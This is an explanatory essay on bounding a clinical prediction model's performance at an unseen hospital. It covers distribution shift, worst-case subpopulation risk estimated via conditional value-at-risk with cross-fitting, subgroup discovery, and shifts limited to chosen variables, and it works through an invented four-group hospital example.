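# Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis for a clinical prediction model's performance in an unknown population

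## Why performance at a new hospital may have no single estimate

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having a disease, or of a later event such as death or readmission, from information such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Developers usually build and test a model on records from one or a few hospitals, and other hospitals then use it on their own patients. The *source* is the hospital or population with labelled records, meaning records that include the outcome. The *target* is the hospital or population where somebody wants to know the model's performance.

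A model's performance at a new hospital can be far from the estimate made on its source data. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used eICU, a public database of records from many American hospitals, and kept 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals with at least 500 stays each. They split the cohort evenly by hospital, trained a logistic regression (a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) on one half to predict death in hospital, and tested it separately at each hospital in the other half. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Cross-validation, which repeatedly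 trains a model on part of the source data and tests it on the rest, gave an AUROC of 0.854. At the individual held-out hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933.

The ratio of observed to predicted deaths also varied between hospitals. It was almost exactly 1 in cross-validation, but one held-out hospital had 44% fewer deaths than the model predicted and another had 43% more. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cross-validation across many centres gives a reasonable estimate for new centres. That seems fair as a statement about the average, because the cross-validated figure was somewhat too high but still close enough to be useful. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model cannot tell from 0.854 whether its own figure would be nearer 0.69 or 0.93.

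Some of this spread must be chance, because a hospital with 500 stays has few deaths from which to estimate an AUROC. But chance cannot explain all such spreads. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected outside tests of the models that Epic, a large American vendor of health records software, supplies to its customers. In one of the studies, the AUROC of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The hospital with the lowest AUROC had 233,875 admissions and a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55, while one of the two with the highest had 172,929 admissions and an interval of 0.71 to 0.72. These intervals are too narrow for chance to explain the difference. All nine AUROCs were also below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites.

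*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that we should expect a model's performance to vary, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. One example is a model that detects hip fractures in radiographs. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a random test sample. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar traits, the AUROC fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched on scanner model, order priority and other details of hospital process. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from how one group of hospitals handled its patients, and there is little reason to expect that part to carry over to a new hospital.

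### Loss, risk and calibration

A *loss* is the penalty for one prediction, and *risk* is the average loss in a population. If a wrong classification has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. The Brier score is also a risk. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the model gives a patient a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Medical writers also use "risk" for a patient's own chance of the outcome, and calling that chance the "outcome probability" avoids confusion.

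Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with an estimate of 10% will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women from outside its development data, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more tumours were malignant than its estimates implied. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and compares patients in pairs, so it is not a risk in the sense above.

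### How source and target can differ

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the source and target in the joint distribution of covariates (the measured patient characteristics) and outcome. Three kinds have their own names.

In a covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same covariates keep the same outcome probability. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular events over ten years from age and diabetes, built in general practice and then used in a diabetes clinic. In an outcome shift, or label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the same outcome keep the same distribution of covariates. The paper's example is detecting strokes on brain scans, first at an ordinary hospital and then at a stroke centre, where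 more patients have had a stroke but strokes presumably look the same on the scan. In the last kind of shift, the outcome probability changes for patients with the same covariates. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a paper on bedside monitoring, describes how this might happen when one hospital intervenes earlier than another, so that fewer of its patients deteriorate from the same physiological state.

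Which performance measure changes depends on the kind of shift. Van Amsterdam proves that under a pure covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUROC can change. Under a pure outcome shift, the AUROC stays the same, but calibration generally changes. He expected prognostic models to be closer to pure covariate shift and diagnostic models to be closer to pure outcome shift. In a registry of cardiovascular models, the relative change in AUROC at external validation did indeed have about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic models. However, only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models.

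Hospitals rarely differ in only one way. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared one Swiss and two American intensive care datasets. Between any two datasets, 18 to 29 of 48 vital signs, laboratory values and similar measurements differed clearly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. Sepsis models transferred unchanged from one dataset to another reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for models trained on the target's full data. The differences in covariates are easy to see in such data, but it is harder to tell how much of the lost performance they account for, because the distribution of outcomes given covariates may also have changed.

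### A hospital with four groups of patients

An invented example shows how patient mix affects the model's performance. A source hospital groups its patients by age and by whether a clinician ordered a certain laboratory test. The model makes few errors among younger untested patients and many among older tested ones. The table gives each group's error rate and its share of patients at the source hospital and at two possible target hospitals.

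| Group | Error rate | Share at source | Share at an older target | Share at a younger target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, untested | 4% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 65, tested | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 65 and over, untested | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| 65 and over, tested | 30% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| **Average error** | | **10%** | **13.2%** | **7.8%** |

At the source, the four groups contribute 2, 2, 3 and 3 percentage points to the overall error rate, for a total of 10%. The model's error rate within each group is the same at both targets, but the different mix of patients raises the average to 13.2% at the older target and lowers it to 7.8% at the younger one.

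*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls variables like age and testing here "prediction error modifiers" because the model's average error varies with them. A target population with a different mix of these variables therefore has a different average error, even if the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way. This is apparently common in practice. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) grades patients at outside hospitals by their similarity to the development data, and attributes the gap between internal and external performance largely to differences in patients rather than a failure of the model.

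Test ordering is a realistic variable to include. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes two hospitals in one network with similar patients, where clinicians ordered the same laboratory test for 11% of patients at one and 23% at the other.

### When the data do fix a single value

Write q₁ to q₄ for the group shares at the target and e₁ to e₄ for the error rates at the source. The calculation in the table is then

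target risk = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃ + q₄e₄.

Reweighting the source patients gives the same number. Older tested patients are twice as common at the older target, so each counts double, and each younger untested patient counts for 0.6. With many covariates, or continuous ones, the sum becomes an average, over the target's patients, of the loss expected for each from the source data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the calculation to sources where outcomes exist only for patients whom clinicians chose to test or follow up.

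The formula depends on two conditions. One is *positivity*, which requires that every kind of patient at the target can also occur at the source. If the target treats children and the source does not, the source provides no error rate for children to put into the sum. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of assessing a model for an intensive care unit using only emergency department records. Some events in intensive care cannot happen in an emergency department, so reweighting the records cannot produce them. An analyst can partly check positivity by looking for target patients with no counterpart at the source, but this is difficult with dozens of covariates because hardly any two patients match closely.

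*Conditional transportability* is the assumption that, given the measured covariates, the outcome has the same distribution in source and target. It rules out the last kind of shift described above. If age band and testing are the only covariates, it means that an older tested patient has the same outcome probability at both hospitals, so the model errs equally often on such patients. There are good reasons to doubt this. Older tested patients are likely to be sicker at a hospital that tests only its sickest patients than at one that tests nearly everyone. Treatment may also differ, as may something unmeasured, such as how long patients wait before they seek help.

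Target covariates without outcomes cannot show whether the assumption holds. Suppose the older target has sent only its age and testing records. If the model errs for 30% of the older tested patients there, as it does at the source, its average error is 13.2%. If it errs for 50% of them, the average is 17.2%. The covariate records are identical in both cases, so more of them would not help to tell the cases apart. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) call the assumption untestable with such data and "uncertain, and even controversial" in many applications.

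A quantity is *point identified* if the assumptions and unlimited data of the kind available would fix its value. When the shares are known and both conditions hold, the older target's error rate is point identified at 13.2%. If the shares are unknown but the groups' error rates are still known, the target might treat only younger untested patients, only older tested ones, or any mixture, so its error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 30%. The error rate is then *partially identified*, meaning that the data and assumptions confine it to a range but do not fix its value. If conditional transportability is also dropped, the range is 0% to 100%, which is uninformative because every error rate falls within it.

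### Three kinds of uncertainty

The choice of which target distributions to regard as possible determines whether the estimate is a single value, a useful range, or a range too wide to be informative. The set of these distributions is called the *shift set* (many papers write "uncertainty set"), and the model's highest risk under any distribution in the set is the *worst-case risk*. Suppose a hospital knows only that between 10% and 30% of its patients are older and tested. It assumes that the rest are divided among the other three groups in the same proportions as at the source, and that every group's error rate is unchanged. Its average error is then between 10% and 14.4%, so the worst-case risk over this shift set is 14.4%.

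That figure is uncertain in three ways. One is sampling error. If the source had 1,000 patients, only 100 of them were older and tested, and an observed error rate of 30% in 100 patients has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. With 100,000 source patients, the margin is less than one point.

Another reason is that the shift within the stated set is unknown. Even if the four error rates from the source had no sampling error, the target's average error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 14.4%, because nobody knows the target's share of older tested patients. A count of the target's patients would narrow this range, but more source records would not.

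The set itself may also be wrong. The true share might be 40%, which would make the average error 16.7%, higher than the supposed worst case. Error rates within groups might also differ from those in the source sample, a possibility the set excluded by assumption. A larger sample from the same source would not resolve this doubt either, and a narrow confidence interval around 14.4% can easily hide it. Deciding how large a shift to allow requires a judgement about hospitals that cannot be made from the source sample alone.

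These are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use similar mathematics for all of them. In distributionally robust optimisation, which trains models to do well under the worst distribution in a set, some sets reflect only sampling variability. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that such a set shrinks as the sample grows, and that researchers who use it assume no distribution shift. A bound over this set may be sound for another sample from the source, yet provide no information about performance at a different hospital.

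### What data the evaluator has

How much an evaluator can conclude depends heavily on what is in hand, and three situations cover most of the work on the subject.

Often there are no target data. A regulator who reviews a model before release, or a developer with a single test set, may not even know which hospitals will use it. All the evidence then comes from the source, so the analyst must choose the shift set by judging how small a subpopulation to protect, which variables may change, or how far the whole distribution may move. The resulting worst-case risk describes a class of hospitals rather than any particular one.

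In other cases, the target can supply covariates but no outcomes. Its administrative records may list every patient's age, diagnoses and tests, while the outcome requires a specialist assessment that nobody has made or a follow-up period that has not ended. The evaluator then knows the patient mix and can calculate a single estimate if conditional transportability is credible. If it is not, the outcome probabilities given covariates remain uncertain. The evaluator can either bound performance with few assumptions or vary those probabilities by a chosen amount. Steingrimsson and colleagues do the latter with an "exponential tilt", which raises or lowers the outcome probability of patients with the same covariates.

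In the third situation, several source hospitals have outcomes, so we can observe how performance varies between them. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on validation, cite a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval (the range expected to contain a new cohort's AUROC) of 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89, which includes both gross overestimation and serious underestimation. Such an interval reflects uncertainty that the pooled figure omits and, unlike a shift set chosen by judgement, is based on observed differences between hospitals. But it treats the next hospital as another draw from the same collection, which is doubtful for, say, a rural clinic when the 24 cohorts came mostly from large hospitals.

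## The worst-performing subpopulation of a given size

An evaluator who has no data from the target hospital can still measure how the model performs on different parts of the source population, since the target's patients may resemble one of them. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate the model's average loss on the worst-performing part that makes up at least a chosen share of the source. This estimate serves as an upper bound on the average loss at the target if its patients resemble any part of at least that size. The method first appeared in a 2021 conference paper, and *Mathematics of Operations Research* later published an expanded version.

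### Which hospitals the shift set includes

The evaluator chooses a list of attributes Z, such as age band and testing, and a subpopulation share α between 0 and 1. A distribution Q of the attributes belongs to the shift set if the source distribution P is a mixture

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α,

where Q′ is the distribution among the remaining patients. In other words, it must be possible to produce Q by selecting at least a fraction α of the source patients according to their attributes.

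An equivalent condition, which is often easier to apply, is that no kind of patient may be more than 1/α times as common at the target as at the source. With α = 20%, a group that makes up 10% of source patients can make up at most 50% of target patients. A group absent from the source must also be absent from the target, so every target in the set satisfies positivity. In the four-group hospital, older tested patients have the largest relative increase at the older target, where their share doubles from 10% to 20%. The older target is therefore in the set if α is 50% or less. A clinic that sees only older tested patients is in the set only if α is 10% or less.

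Only the mix of attributes changes within this set. This amounts to conditional transportability given Z alone, extended to any covariates that Z leaves out, which is a strong assumption if Z includes few variables.

### Why the worst case is a tail average

The *conditional risk* μ(Z) is the average loss among patients who share the attributes Z. In the four-group hospital, it is each group's error rate: 4%, 20%, 10% and 30%. The target's risk is the average of these rates, weighted by each group's share of the target population.

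The worst 20% consists of patients from the group with the highest error rate, then the next highest, until they make up 20% of the source. Older tested patients are 10% of the source and have a 30% error rate, and younger tested patients are another 10% and have a 20% error rate, so the average error is 25%. The worst 40% also includes older untested patients, who are 30% of the source and have a 10% error rate. Only 20 of those 30 percentage points are needed, so the average error is (10 × 30% + 10 × 20% + 20 × 10%) / 40 = 17.5%. Expanding the worst subpopulation beyond the minimum size α can only add patients with equal or lower error rates, so larger subpopulations don't need to be searched.

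The same argument works for any distribution of μ(Z). The worst-case risk, W(α), is the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of patients with the highest values. People in finance call this quantity *conditional value-at-risk* and use it to measure a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes.

The worst 40% should include only some of the people tied at a 10% error rate, just enough to reach 40%, which gives an average of 17.5%. Averaging only over groups with an error rate above 10% gives 25%, and including everyone at 10% or more gives 16%. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, applies the same tail average to treatment effects. He notes that it lies between those two alternatives and, unlike them, changes continuously with α.

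There is also a formula for W(α) that avoids selecting patients. Let w(Z) be the number of times as common patients with attributes Z are at the target as at the source. It averages 1 over the source and lies between 0 and 1/α. Write E for an average over source patients and (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then for any number η,

target risk = E[wμ] = η + E[w(μ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E[(μ − η)₊].

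The inequality holds because w is at most 1/α where μ exceeds η, while patients with μ below η can only reduce the sum. So every choice of η gives an upper bound on the risk at every target in the set. The two sides are equal if w is 1/α wherever μ is above η and 0 wherever it is below. That is possible when η is the threshold that cuts off the top fraction α of patients, which is the (1 − α) quantile of μ(Z). Therefore

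W(α) = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] }.

This is called the *dual* of the original problem, and it replaces a search over distributions with a search over a single number, η. For the worst 40%, the best η is the quantile, 10%. Two groups lie above it, by 20 and 10 points, and each has a tenth of the patients, so the average excess over all patients is 3 points. Dividing by 0.4 gives 7.5, and adding the 10 gives 17.5% again. With η = 12%, the formula gives 18.5%, a valid but looser bound.

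### How the choice of attributes decides the answer

The table gives the worst-case error in the same hospital for different lists of attributes.

| Attributes in Z | Worst 20% | Worst 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Age band | 15% | 15% |
| Testing | 25% | 15.6% |
| Age band and testing | 25% | 17.5% |
| All covariates and the outcome | 50% | 25% |

In the last row, the evaluator also allows subpopulations to be picked by outcome. A patient's covariates and outcome together determine whether the model errs, so μ(Z) is either 0 or 1 for everyone. The worst 20% then contains all the misclassified patients, who are 10% of the source, and an equal number of correctly classified ones, so its error is 50%. More generally, a model with overall error rate e has a worst-case error of min(1, e/α), so the bound adds no information to the average error rate the evaluator already had. A model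 that makes all its errors in one ward gets the same bound as a model with the same overall error rate whose errors are spread evenly through the hospital.

With no attributes, the bound is also just the average, because no shift is possible. The useful choices lie between these extremes.

Adding an attribute never lowers the worst case, because any subpopulation defined by age can also be defined by age and testing. Kallus proves the corresponding result for treatment effects. But a short list can understate the worst case. The 15% for age alone depends on clinicians testing the same share of older patients everywhere, yet they test a quarter of them at the source and a third at the older target. A geriatric hospital that tested a third of its patients would have an error rate of 16.7%, above the supposed worst case. An evaluator should therefore include attributes that are likely to differ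 between hospitals and to affect the model's errors. The evaluator can hold fixed the distribution of any attribute that is unlikely to change.

Choosing the share α requires a similar judgement. Li and colleagues suggest using a real group as a guide. In their warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up about 5% of those patients, so α = 5% covers every group of at least that size that the attributes can describe. Alternatively, the evaluator can set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit.

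### Estimating the worst case from records

With four groups, an evaluator can estimate μ(Z) by averaging the losses in each group. With dozens of attributes this no longer works, because each patient has few or no similar patients in the records whose losses could be averaged with theirs. Li and colleagues address this in several steps, using records held out from training the prediction model.

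1. Divide the records into several parts, or folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train a second model to predict each patient's loss from Z. Call its prediction μ̂(Z). Any machine learning method will do, and in 2021 they used gradient-boosted decision trees.
3. On those same folds, find the (1 − α) quantile of μ̂(Z). Flag every patient in the remaining fold whose predicted loss is at least that high.
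4. In the remaining fold, calculate the dual formula with μ̂ in place of μ.
5. Correct the result by adding the average of (loss − μ̂)/α, counting unflagged patients as 0.
6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues used the dual formula without the correction in the fifth step. Any error in μ̂ carries over directly into such a "plug-in" estimate. Suppose μ(Z) is spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so the worst 20% of patients have an average error of 18%. If μ̂ is one percentage point too high for everyone, the plug-in estimate is 19%. The correction subtracts the extra point, because the flagged patients' average error is one point lower than predicted.

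If exactly a fraction α of the patients are flagged, the predictions cancel, and the corrected estimate is the observed average loss of the flagged patients. The second model then affects the estimate only by determining which patients are flagged. Flagging the wrong patients near the threshold changes the estimate little, because patients just above and just below it have nearly the same conditional risk. As a result, the estimate's error can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as for an ordinary average of n patients, even if μ̂ improves more slowly. Li and colleagues prove this and derive a confidence interval, assuming that the errors in μ̂ and the quantile shrink faster than n^(−1/3).

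Repeating this across folds, called *cross-fitting*, uses all the records while applying the second model only to patients it was not trained on. Otherwise, a very flexible second model could memorise each patient's loss and flag exactly the patients whom the prediction model got wrong. In the four-group hospital, that would give the uninformative 50% again.

A second model that is too smooth causes the opposite problem. Suppose that one in thirty of the older untested patients has a rare condition, recorded in Z, and that the prediction model errs for 60% of them. Patients with the condition make up 1% of the source, so the worst 1% has a 60% error rate. A smooth μ̂ may predict about the same loss for them as for other older untested patients, around 10%, and flag older tested patients instead. The correction then accurately measures the flagged patients' error rate, but that rate is 30%,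 half that of the worst 1%. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that smoothing can cause this underestimation when the subpopulation is small.

This error tends to make the model's worst-case performance look better than it is. The flagged patients are a subpopulation of size α, so their true average loss cannot exceed the worst case, and any failure to flag the right patients lowers the estimate. Li and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples allows for this, but it includes a term for how badly the chosen type of second model can fit μ, multiplied by 2/α, which is 40 at α = 5%. An evaluator does not know the size of that misfit, so an ordinary confidence interval may be much too narrow.

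Small values of α also increase the variance. Of 10,000 test patients, 2,000 are in the worst 20%, but only 100 are in the worst 1%. If about a quarter of the predictions are wrong in each group, the 95% margin of error is roughly two percentage points for the larger group and eight or nine for the smaller one. Subbaswamy and colleagues point to a factor of 1/α² in the variance formula, but the variance usually grows at a rate closer to 1/α because only a fraction α of the patients contribute to the tail.

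Li and colleagues checked the method in a simulation. They reversed the relationship between covariates and outcome for the 5% of cases with the highest values of one covariate, then estimated the worst-case loss at α = 30%. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000, the estimates approached the true value of 0.647. This is a useful check on the calculation, but an easy one, because the tail was six times as large as the badly predicted group and Z consisted of a single covariate.

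### A dispute over the correction

Subbaswamy and colleagues had proposed a similar estimator in 2021, for shifts that may hold some variables fixed. If nothing is held fixed, it estimates the average

η + (1/α) E[(μ − η)₊] + (1/α) E[1{μ ≥ η}(ℓ − μ)],

where ℓ is the patient's loss and 1{μ ≥ η} is 1 for flagged patients and 0 for others. Both μ and η come from the other folds. Li and colleagues minimise over η in the remaining fold instead, and treat only μ and the flags as unknown functions to estimate beforehand.

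In their expanded paper, Li and colleagues object that the 2021 estimator "does not appear debiased". They argue that it treats the quantile η as a separate unknown, so it needs to correct for errors in η as well as in μ. They also call the proof incorrect, in part because it uses Danskin's theorem, which concerns how the optimal value of a problem changes, although the formula above contains no optimisation.

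We can test the objection to the estimator directly. To be debiased in the relevant sense, an estimator must be Neyman orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the estimated quantities have no first-order effect on its expected value. The derivative of that expected value with respect to each quantity should therefore be zero at the true values, μ₀ and η₀.

Take η first, with μ equal to μ₀. The last term averages zero, because patients with the same attributes have an average loss of μ₀. What remains is η + (1/α) E[(μ₀ − η)₊], whose slope in η is

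1 − (1/α) × (the share of patients with μ₀ above η).

At the true quantile that share is exactly α, so the slope is zero. This is expected because the true quantile minimises the dual formula, and a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum.

If η stays at η₀ and μ₀ changes to μ₀ + tδ(Z), where δ is any pattern of error and t is small, the second term of the formula changes at the rate (1/α) E[1{μ₀ ≥ η₀}δ]. The correction contains −μ for the same patients, so it changes at the same rate in the opposite direction. Some patients near the threshold also gain or lose their flag, but the flag multiplies ℓ − μ, which averages zero at the true μ. The total derivative is therefore zero again.

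The estimating formula is therefore debiased in both μ and η if μ(Z) has no ties at the threshold. Li and colleagues are right that treating η as a separate unknown creates a second condition, but the formula already satisfies it. In the example with μ spread evenly between 0% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in the quantile changes the answer from 18% to 18.125%. Half that error changes it to about 18.03%, which is a quarter of the effect. The two papers' expressions for the limiting variance also agree when no variables are held fixed, which suggests that the estimators behave alike in large samples.

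The criticism of the proof is stronger, because Danskin's theorem does not apply to a formula with a plugged-in η. But the derivative does not depend on that theorem, and the proof reaches the same cancellation. Besides zero derivatives, a proof needs the remaining error to be small enough. The standard theorem requires the formula to be twice differentiable. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not, so they bound the remainder differently, by assuming that the errors in μ̂ and the quantile shrink faster than n^(−1/3). Li and colleagues make a similar assumption. Before the expanded paper, Kallus also used the fact that the tail average solves an optimisation problem to build an estimator that tolerates errors in the functions it relies on.

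Ties are an exception. In the four-group hospital at α = 40%, 30% of patients are exactly at the threshold of 10%, and the dual formula has a sharp corner there instead of a flat minimum. An estimated quantile of 12% raises the answer from 17.5% to 18.5%, which is no longer a negligible error. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose adding a tiny random number to each μ̂ to break the ties, and prove that this changes the worst-case risk by no more than the largest number added.

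### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can cause serious harm. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients whose clinicians had found their doses by trial and error. They compared four models that predict the square root of the dose: linear regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients), a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. The loss was the squared error. Z contained every feature available to the models, including demographics, genetic markers, other medicines and existing conditions.

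Earlier work had found that a linear model predicted doses at least as well on average as more complicated ones. Li and colleagues checked whether it did worse on small subpopulations, and found that its worst-case loss closely matched those of the other three models down to α = 5%. At that size, all four models did badly, with losses up to six times their averages.

A sixfold increase is large, though well below the theoretical limit. If a loss is never negative, its average in the worst subpopulation can be at most 1/α times its overall average, which is 20 times at α = 5%. So this bound contains information about the models, unlike the one that selects patients by outcome. One possible explanation for the high losses is that some patients' doses are difficult to predict from the recorded features, and the similar results of four different models are consistent with that.

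The precision is also uncertain. Five per cent of the data is only about 240 patients, and the second model selected them using a long list of features. The error bars show variation over 50 random runs on the same dataset, not the uncertainty from having only 4,788 patients. The experiment compares the models' weaknesses within the source but did not test them at another hospital, so it does not show whether the bound held elsewhere.

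The second experiment did include later data. Li and colleagues compared four models that classify land use in satellite images into 62 categories, using 11,483 validation images taken no later than 2013. Three of the models had almost the same accuracy, 61%, and the fourth had 59% but the lowest average loss. Their worst-case losses differed much more, and the lowest was that of a version of CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP was 56% accurate, while the others were 51% to 53% accurate. On images of Africa, its average loss was 3.08, while theirs were between 4.46 and 5.61.

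So the model chosen using the worst-case measure later did best, and choosing by average loss would have led to a different one. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison of four models. Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier studies had found it unusually robust, so its success was not very surprising.

### Listing groups in advance or searching for them

The usual alternative is to choose a list of groups and test the model on each. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the groups in submissions to American regulators are typically based on age, sex, race, the imaging device and protocol, or the type and size of the lesion. Such analyses "generally require prior knowledge of the important subgroups".

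One model in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) predicted death in hospital from the records of 212,140 patients. Its AUROC was 0.83 overall, but ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across six age groups. It was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and ranged from 0.80 to 0.84 across racial and ethnic groups. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues also tried several ways to train models for the worst-performing group, across five prediction tasks. With few exceptions, these did no better than ordinary training on everyone's data.

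With a fixed list of groups, clinicians know what each group means, and each estimate is an ordinary average or AUROC that needs no second model. But testing one attribute at a time can miss combinations where the model does worse. In the four-group hospital, the worst age band has an error rate of 15% and the worst testing group has 25%, while older tested patients have 30%. Li and colleagues found that errors in the warfarin data varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one separately. The worst-case bound covers every large enough combination that Z can describe, but the worst subpopulation may be a scattered collection of patients with no obvious description.

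In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this problem by searching for the worst subpopulation first and describing it afterwards. Their method, AFISP, finds the patients with the highest expected loss given a set of attributes. It then learns short rules, such as "anaemia and lung disease", that identify groups among these patients. Finally, it keeps only the groups whose performance is clearly below a chosen threshold after adjusting for the number of groups tested.

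They applied AFISP to a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. The data covered 60,998 admissions to five hospitals, and the attributes were 91 features, including more than 80 existing conditions. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. They set the threshold at 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model, and the worst subpopulation fell below it when it made up about 10% of the data or less. Within the worst 10%, AFISP identified 13 groups, nine of which were defined by more than one feature. The lowest AUROC was 0.81, among 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease.

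No list exists of the groups on which the model truly performs poorly, so Subbaswamy and colleagues checked these results against an exhaustive search. A program called Slice Finder tested all 34,716 groups that one or two features could define, and reported 748 with poor performance. These included all 13 of AFISP's groups, and most of the rest resembled at least one of the 13. AFISP's list was therefore much shorter but left out some groups, although the ones least like its own had relatively high AUROCs of about 0.9 or more. The groups also helped improve the model. When the researchers added training data from patients with anaemia and lung disease, the AUROC rose both in that group and overall.

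A model's performance figure can be low for a group because of which patients are in it, even if the model works just as well for them as for similar patients elsewhere. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model of persistent opioid use after surgery that seemed to work much better for Black patients than for White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, so it came partly from who was in each group. The same happened with a second model. Low figures for the groups that AFISP finds could also come partly from who is in them. For example, patients who all have sepsis or acute respiratory failure may be so alike that they are hard for any model to rank.

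## Shifts confined to chosen variables

In the four-group hospital, clinicians had tested everyone in the worst 20% of patients, but those patients were also older, with half aged 65 or over compared with 40% at the source. An evaluator who wants to know only the effect of ordering more tests gets a result that partly reflects age. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in real records. When they let all the covariates of a diagnostic model shift, the ages in the worst-performing 60% of the sample differed substantially from those in the whole sample. They proposed a method that lets one practice, such as test ordering, change while the patients stay the same.

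Clinicians order certain tests when they suspect sepsis, so a test order can help a model predict sepsis whatever the result. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early version of Epic's sepsis model. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning lowered it to 0.47, which is no better than chance. For an updated version of the model, a similar restriction lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that such restrictions also change the mix of patients, so the drop does not measure exactly how much a model's performance depends on clinicians' suspicions.

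### Changing the tests but not the patients

The evaluator sorts all the variables, including the outcome, into three sets. *Immutable* variables, F, keep their source distribution. *Mutable* variables, M, may change their distribution among patients with the same F. All other variables, D, are *dependent*, which means that they change only as a consequence of the change in M. The source distribution is a product of three factors,

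P(F, M, D) = P(F) × P(M | F) × P(D | M, F),

and the shift replaces only the middle one, P(M | F), with a new distribution Q(M | F). If F is empty and M contains every covariate, this is an ordinary covariate shift.

In the four-group hospital, age band is immutable and testing is mutable. Every target population in the shift set therefore has 60% younger and 40% older patients, and each of the four groups keeps its error rate. Only the testing rates within the two age bands can differ.

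The subpopulation share α limits the size of the shift, as before. Let h(F, M) be the fraction of patients with given values of F and M that the evaluator selects, and μ(F, M) their conditional risk. The worst-case risk is

the maximum over h of (1/α) E[h(F, M) μ(F, M)],

subject to 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 and E[h(F, M) | F] = α for every value of F.

The condition on E[h | F] keeps the distribution of F the same as in the source. For example, the evaluator must select the same fraction of younger patients as of older ones, so the age mix does not change. Equivalently, among patients with the same F, no value of M may become more than 1/α times as common.

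With α = 20%, the evaluator selects the worst fifth of each age band. Clinicians tested a quarter of the older patients, so the worst fifth of that band consists entirely of tested patients, with an error rate of 30%. They tested only a sixth of the younger patients, so the worst fifth of that band includes every tested patient and a few untested ones, with an average error rate of 17.3%. The worst-case risk is 0.6 × 17.3% + 0.4 × 30% = 22.4%, compared with 25% when age may shift as well. This worst case corresponds to a hospital that tests 90% of its patients, whereas the source tests 20%.

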